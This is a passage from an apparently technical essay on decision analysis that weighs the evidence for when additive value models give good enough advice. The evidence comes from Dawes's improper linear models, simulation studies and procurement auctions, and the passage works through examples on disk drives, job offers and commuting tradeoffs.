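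Recent learning methods deal with parts of the problem. *CHOQOLATE* models interactions only between pairs of criteria and trains the coefficients inside a neural network. The coefficients cannot be negative, so improving an input can never lower the score. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) fits preferences while selecting a small set of criteria, which keeps the model readable, but it leaves interactions between criteria to future research.

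*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such methods. It considers people who score something on several criteria and then give an overall evaluation. In the worst case, the estimates of their preferences can be badly wrong, even if the model allows a nonlinear scale for each criterion and includes a term for every possible interaction.

An analyst who can question the client has an advantage over these methods, which are limited to the decisions supplied. To find out whether speed is worth more on a large drive, the analyst can ask about speed and size directly, holding price and everything else fixed. If each of the two attributes has two levels, four valuations are enough to answer the question, and repeating them shows how reliable the answer is. If the client can also explain why the attributes interact, the analyst has a reason to add that interaction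 to the model and leave out the others.

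## When an additive model is close enough

An additive model can produce good advice even for a client whose tradeoffs vary, because the advice is wrong only if the model's errors change which option ranks first. Psychologists and decision analysts have defended additive models this way since the 1970s. Their evidence is strong for predictions judged over many cases, but weaker for a choice between two offers of similar value.

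### Why sums predict well

The best-known defence of additive models comes from research on predicting outcomes, not on modelling preferences. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) compared human judges with weighted sums of the same information. In one case, 29 experienced judges used personality test scores to predict whether psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. In others, students predicted graduate students' grades, an admissions committee rated applicants whom the faculty rated again years later, and people estimated the values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses.

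Dawes decided in advance whether each piece of information should raise or lower the prediction, then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each problem. The table gives the average correlations between the predictions and the true outcome.

| | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
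| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every row, and equal weights did better still. Equal weights even beat the fitted weights for the two groups of students, because there were too few students to estimate the weights reliably. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes later called such models "improper", meaning that their weights are not chosen to give the best prediction.

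Dawes gave three reasons why sums do so well:

- A sum is a good approximation to any rule in which more of each attribute always counts in the same direction. Edwards relied on the same property in 1976.
- Random error in the outcome shrinks all the fitted weights by the same factor on average, so their ratios stay the same.
- Error in the attributes makes the best rule more like a sum. Suppose a job requires two skills, and no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. If the test scores are unreliable, a candidate who barely passes both tests may well lack one of the skills. An employer should therefore have more confidence in a candidate who barely passes one test and does very well on the other.

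The third reason applies only to some decision analyses, because analysts often know a flat's rent or a drive's capacity exactly. The second applies more widely, because clients' judgments contain random error. For example, in von Winterfeldt's 1976 experiment, a crude sum predicted people's cash values nearly as well as their own earlier answers did.

The ellipses provide the best test of whether interactions matter, because the experimenters knew the rule that determined each ellipse's true value. They scored each ellipse on size, eccentricity and greyness, multiplied each pair of scores and added the three products. Under this rule, the tradeoff between any two attributes depends on the third. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an ellipse scores 0.2 on size and 0.8 on greyness. A small increase in its size score is worth four times as much as an equal increase in its greyness score if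 eccentricity is 0, but 1.5 times as much if eccentricity is 1. An equally weighted sum of the three scores still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

In the other cases, nobody knew the true rule. These cases show that the exact weights matter little for prediction, but they provide much less evidence about interactions.

### The flat maximum

Dawes called this insensitivity a "flat maximum", a term he took from 1972 work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards. A problem has a flat maximum if solutions some way from the best one are nearly as good. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards, whom Engel and Wellman cite against additive models, therefore also gave a reason to tolerate them.

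A prediction from one attribute shows how this works. Measure the attribute and the outcome in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. If an analyst predicts the outcome by multiplying the attribute by b, the mean squared error is

1 − r² + (b − r)².

The best choice is b = r, which leaves an error of about 0.50 if r is 0.71. Any other b adds the square of its distance from r, so small mistakes add little error. Being off by 0.1 adds only 0.01, and being off by 0.3 adds 0.09.

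Dawes also considered four uncorrelated attributes whose best weights are 2, 1, −2 and −1. Someone who uses 1, 2, −1 and −2 instead has confused which attributes matter more, but their totals still correlate 0.80 with the right ones. Dawes repeated von Winterfeldt and Edwards's warning that there is no clear mathematical answer to "how flat is flat". The answer depends on what a given loss means to the decision maker.

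### Errors in the client's answers

An additive model can also be more accurate than asking for an overall rating of each option. Suppose a client rates four equally important attributes from 0 to 100, with a typical error of 10 points each. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of 5. If the client's overall ratings have a typical error of 10, the additive score is more accurate even if it leaves out an interaction worth 8 points, because 5² + 8² is less than 10². Errors that push every rating in the same direction do not cancel, so a client who is generous about everything gains less from rating attributes separately.

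The same reasoning applies to richer models, which remove the error from ignoring an interaction but depend more heavily on individual answers. Take the four disk drives. A model with a separate value for each drive can fit any interaction, but it reproduces every error in the buyer's four answers. The best additive fit has one number fewer and averages out a quarter of the random variation, at the price of missing each true value by $10. If the buyer's answers are typically wrong by σ dollars, the mean squared errors are

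- σ² for the model with four separate values, and
- ¾σ² + 100 for the additive model.

The additive model is closer to the truth, on average, when σ is more than $20. If the errors were independent, asking every question four times and averaging the answers would halve σ, so the richer model becomes the better choice as the analyst collects more answers to each question.

Additive models vary in flexibility. *Expressiveness and robustness measures* used simulations to study additive value functions that analysts infer from clients' choices between pairs of options. It found that making the function more flexible helps it represent the client's choices, but also makes the recommendation depend more on which of the many fitting functions the analyst uses.

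### Stewart's simulated decisions

Predicting grades is different from recommending one option, so Stewart (1996) simulated decision-makers choosing among options, none of which was better than another on every attribute. Their true preferences were additive over an ideal list of attributes, but the simulated analyst left out some attributes, used some that partly measured the same thing, and relied on some inconsistent answers.

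Additive models still recovered the true rankings well when the flaws were moderate and the analyst took enough care over the value curves. Stewart identified shifts in people's reference points as potentially one of the most serious problems. A reference point is the level of an attribute that a person sees as separating gains from losses, and the way an analyst asks a question can shift it.

Durbach's (2003) thesis, *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, which Stewart supervised, extended these simulations to uncertain outcomes. Each problem had 15 options and seven attributes, whose levels varied across 50 possible futures. True preferences followed a multiplicative utility function, while the analyst used an additive one. To violate independence, Durbach mixed attributes in pairs. With 30 per cent mixing, for example, each score was 70 per cent the intended attribute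 and 30 per cent its partner.

The table shows the average true rank of the option that the additive model placed first. A perfect model would score 1 and a random choice 8. Each row averages over the errors in the other rows, so even the first column reflects some of those errors.

| Source of error | Least error | More error | Most error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing attributes (none, one, two) | 2.41 | 3.22 | 4.12 |
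| Mixed attributes (0, 10, 30 per cent) | 3.07 | 3.14 | 3.55 |
| Straight segments in each curve (four, two, one) | 2.99 | 3.22 | 3.55 |
| Shift in reference level (0, 0.1) | 3.08 | 3.42 | |

Leaving out one attribute caused a loss of 0.81 of a place, compared with 0.48 for 30 per cent mixing and 0.07 for 10 per cent mixing. Durbach made the less important attributes more likely to be left out, so this comparison understates the harm of omitting an attribute at random. Replacing a four-part curve with a straight line also did slightly more harm than the heaviest mixing.

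Stewart found that straight lines gave extremely poor results. Durbach attributes his own milder result to using only one shape of curve, which a straight line fits fairly well. From simulations of methods that build a value function interactively, Stewart (1993) also concluded that analysts need to model curves. These results count against Edwards's advice to replace curves with straight lines whenever more of an attribute is always better.

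Mistakes in the weights can also lead to worse choices. In a separate experiment without the errors in the table, the average true rank of the chosen option was 1.53 when the weights were correct, 1.97 with random errors of up to 0.05 in each weight, and 2.90 with errors of up to 0.10. Errors of up to 0.10 are severe when there are seven attributes, because the average weight is 0.14, but they show that the maximum is not flat everywhere.

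An analyst with an hour to spare may therefore help more by looking for a missing attribute, or by drawing the curves more carefully, than by modelling a mild interaction. But the simulations do not directly test the kind of dependence found in the disk drives, so they provide little evidence about how well an additive model serves someone whose tradeoffs change sharply. Mixing two attributes in the simulations makes them poor measures of what the person cares about, while the buyer's size and speed interact even though they are measured perfectly. Durbach's multiplicative function also does not by itself make any tradeoff depend on a third attribute.

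### From a good fit to a wrong purchase

John and von Winterfeldt (1982), in *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, taught 20 students either an additive or a multiplicative rule for pricing diamonds by size and quality. Each student made 100 guesses and received the true price after each one. An analyst who did not know which rule a student had learned then interviewed the student to try to recover it.

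Almost all the recovered models had average correlations above 0.9 with the true prices, including the additive models of multiplicative rules. But the additive models' largest error for any diamond was clearly worse. John and von Winterfeldt argue that correlation is an insensitive measure when value rises with every attribute, and that correlation matters mainly to someone who needs a complete ranking. Most decision makers need only the best option.

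The largest error is useful to know because it limits how much a buyer can lose by following the model. If the model estimates each option's value to within $10, it can at worst overvalue one option by $10 and undervalue another by $10, so the buyer can lose at most $20 by choosing the wrong one.

The additive fit to the disk drives correlates 0.98 with their true values. It can still come close to that limit, because it sets the value of speed at $40 on every drive, when speed is worth $20 on a small drive and $60 on a large one.

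| | Extra price of speed | Choice under the additive model | Better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drive | $30 | Fast | Slow | $10 |
| Large drive | $50 | Slow | Fast | $10 |

The model leads to the right choice when the extra price is below $20 or above $40. Between those prices, the loss on a small drive rises with the extra price, from almost nothing near $20 to almost $20 near $40.

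How much this matters depends on how often prices fall in the range where the model gives the wrong choice. Suppose the extra price of speed is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80. A buyer of small drives would then choose wrongly a quarter of the time and lose an average of $10 each time, so the expected loss is $2.50 a drive, the same as for large drives. If the model's value for speed were off by $10 instead of $20, the buyer would be wrong half as often and lose half as much each time, and the expected loss would fall to about 63 cents.

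This is the flat maximum again, since halving the error divides the expected loss by four. But the average loss is low because it includes many prices at which the choice is easy. If competition keeps the extra price between $20 and $60, the expected loss doubles to $5 a drive. A buyer already quoted $30 for speed on a small drive is certain to lose $10 by following the model.

### After the poor options have gone

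Removing dominated options makes the additive approximation worse because it removes the easy comparisons. Any sensible method ranks a dominated option below one that is better on every attribute, so including such pairs in a simulation makes the method look more accurate than it is. Durbach built his options to avoid this problem. As Edwards noted, the options that remain tend to be strong on one attribute and weak on another, and an additive model may misjudge those combinations.

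For example, suppose drives score 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 on size and on speed, and a drive's worth in dollars is ten times the product of its scores. Across all 25 combinations, the best additive fit is 50 times the sum of the scores, minus 250, and it correlates 0.93 with the true worth. Now suppose suppliers can make a drive faster only by making it smaller, so the two scores always add to 10.

| Size and speed | 1 and 9 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 9 and 1 |
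|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | $90 | $210 | $250 | $210 | $90 |
| Additive fit | $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |

The model now assigns all the drives the same value, so a buyer who follows it takes the cheapest. If the largest, slowest drive costs $120 and the balanced one costs $130, the buyer saves $10 but gives up $160 of value, a net loss of $150.

An analyst can correct this error by fitting the additive model only to the five drives on offer. Because size determines speed among these five, a curve for size alone can reproduce all their values. But the new model would give the wrong value if a supplier offered a drive that was both large and fast, so the analyst would have to refit it whenever the list of offers changed.

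Mistaken weights also do more harm when attributes are negatively correlated. In Dawes's example with four attributes, the totals from the right and wrong weights correlated 0.80. That correlation rises to 0.93 if the two attributes that count in favour correlate 0.5 with each other and the two that count against do too. It falls to 0.50 if both correlations are −0.5, and to zero if both are −0.8. Dawes drew his evidence from areas such as student admissions, where good grades and good test scores usually go together. Among the last few offers a buyer is choosing between, an offer that is better on one attribute is often worse on another.

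### The surplus lost in auctions

Engel and Wellman measured the effect of this kind of error in simulated procurement auctions. They generated random preferences for a buyer and random costs for five sellers, with three or four levels for each attribute. They ran two auctions, one with prices for groups of interacting attributes and one with a separate price for every attribute. They scored each auction by its surplus, the contract's worth to the buyer minus the seller's cost, as a percentage of the highest surplus possible with any seller and contract.

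The additive auction did worst when all the attributes belonged to one interacting group, achieving only 70 per cent of the possible surplus, while the auction with group prices achieved nearly all of it. The buyer's preferences in this test were completely random, so even which level of an attribute the buyer preferred could depend on the other attributes.

The additive auction did much better when the buyer always preferred more of each attribute, as one would expect from Dawes's and Edwards's arguments. It also improved when the attributes formed many small groups instead of one large one. But in most of these cases it still produced significantly less surplus than the auction with group prices. Engel and Wellman point out that losing even 5 to 10 per cent of the surplus matters in a large procurement.

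The additive auction lost more surplus the more strongly attributes complemented each other, but it performed well with substitutes unless the substitution effect was extreme. This is surprising at first, because John and von Winterfeldt show that an additive model describes tradeoffs between substitutes badly when the options are good.

The likely explanation is that when attributes are substitutes, choosing the wrong one of several good options loses little value. Suppose an option is worth v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are its scores from 0 to 1 on two attributes. Any option that scores at least 0.8 on both is worth between 0.96 and 1, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.04. If the attributes are complements and an option is worth v₁v₂, the same options are worth between 0.64 and 1.

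Engel and Wellman think their comparison favours the additive auction, because they fitted its values to 300 contracts whose true worth they knew. A real analyst would have to ask the buyer for a single value of speed without specifying the drive's size, and the buyer's answer would depend on which size came to mind. But they drew the interactions at random, and a real buyer's may be weaker. Their results show which conditions make an additive model risky, but 30 per cent is not an estimate of the loss in a typical auction. Engel and Wellman accept an additive approximation when preferences are nearly additive or when the auction must finish within a few rounds.

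### Deciding whether to ask more questions

An analyst can estimate the stakes in a particular decision before building a full non-additive model:

1. Find the best option under the additive model.
2. Add the interaction that the independence check revealed, even if the figures are rough, and find the best option again.
3. If both models recommend the same option, repeat the second step with the largest interaction the client considers plausible. If the recommendation still does not change, keep the additive model.
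4. If the recommendations differ, value both options under the model with the interaction. The difference is what the client would lose by following the additive model if the interaction is real.

The job seeker from the independence check would give up $4,000 a year to shorten the trip from 60 minutes to 30 if the job had no remote days, but only $800 if it had four. Suppose an additive model uses the midpoint, $2,400. Two jobs both offer four remote days. One pays $60,000 with a 60-minute trip, and the other pays $58,000 with a 30-minute trip.

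| | $60,000, 60 minutes | $58,000, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | $60,000 | $60,400 |
| Model with the interaction | $60,000 | $58,800 |

The job with the shorter trip is ahead by $400 in the additive model, and the job with the higher salary is ahead by $1,200 in the model with the interaction. If the second job paid $55,000 instead, the first job would be ahead in both models, and further questions about commuting would be pointless for this choice.

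Wrongly ignoring the interaction costs the job seeker $1,200 a year, but asking more questions to find out whether it is real is worth less than that, because the job seeker can already choose the job with the smaller expected loss. Suppose the job seeker thinks each model is equally likely to be right. Taking the $60,000 job loses $400 if the additive model is right, an expected loss of $200. Taking the other job loses $1,200 if the interaction is real, an expected loss of $600. The job seeker should therefore take the $60,000 job, and even a perfect answer about the interaction would be worth only the $200 a year in expected loss that remains.

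Questions are most valuable when the interaction has a one-in-four chance of being real, because the two jobs then have the same expected loss, $300 a year. Avoiding that loss is probably worth an hour's conversation, but not a week of interviews.

If the model's values are not in money, the analyst can use one of the client's tradeoffs to convert the loss into money. Suppose two water-supply plans differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cutting the cost by €1 million adds 0.4. The loss is equivalent to €50,000, provided the value of money is roughly constant over that range. The analyst can compare that sum with the cost of another round of interviews.
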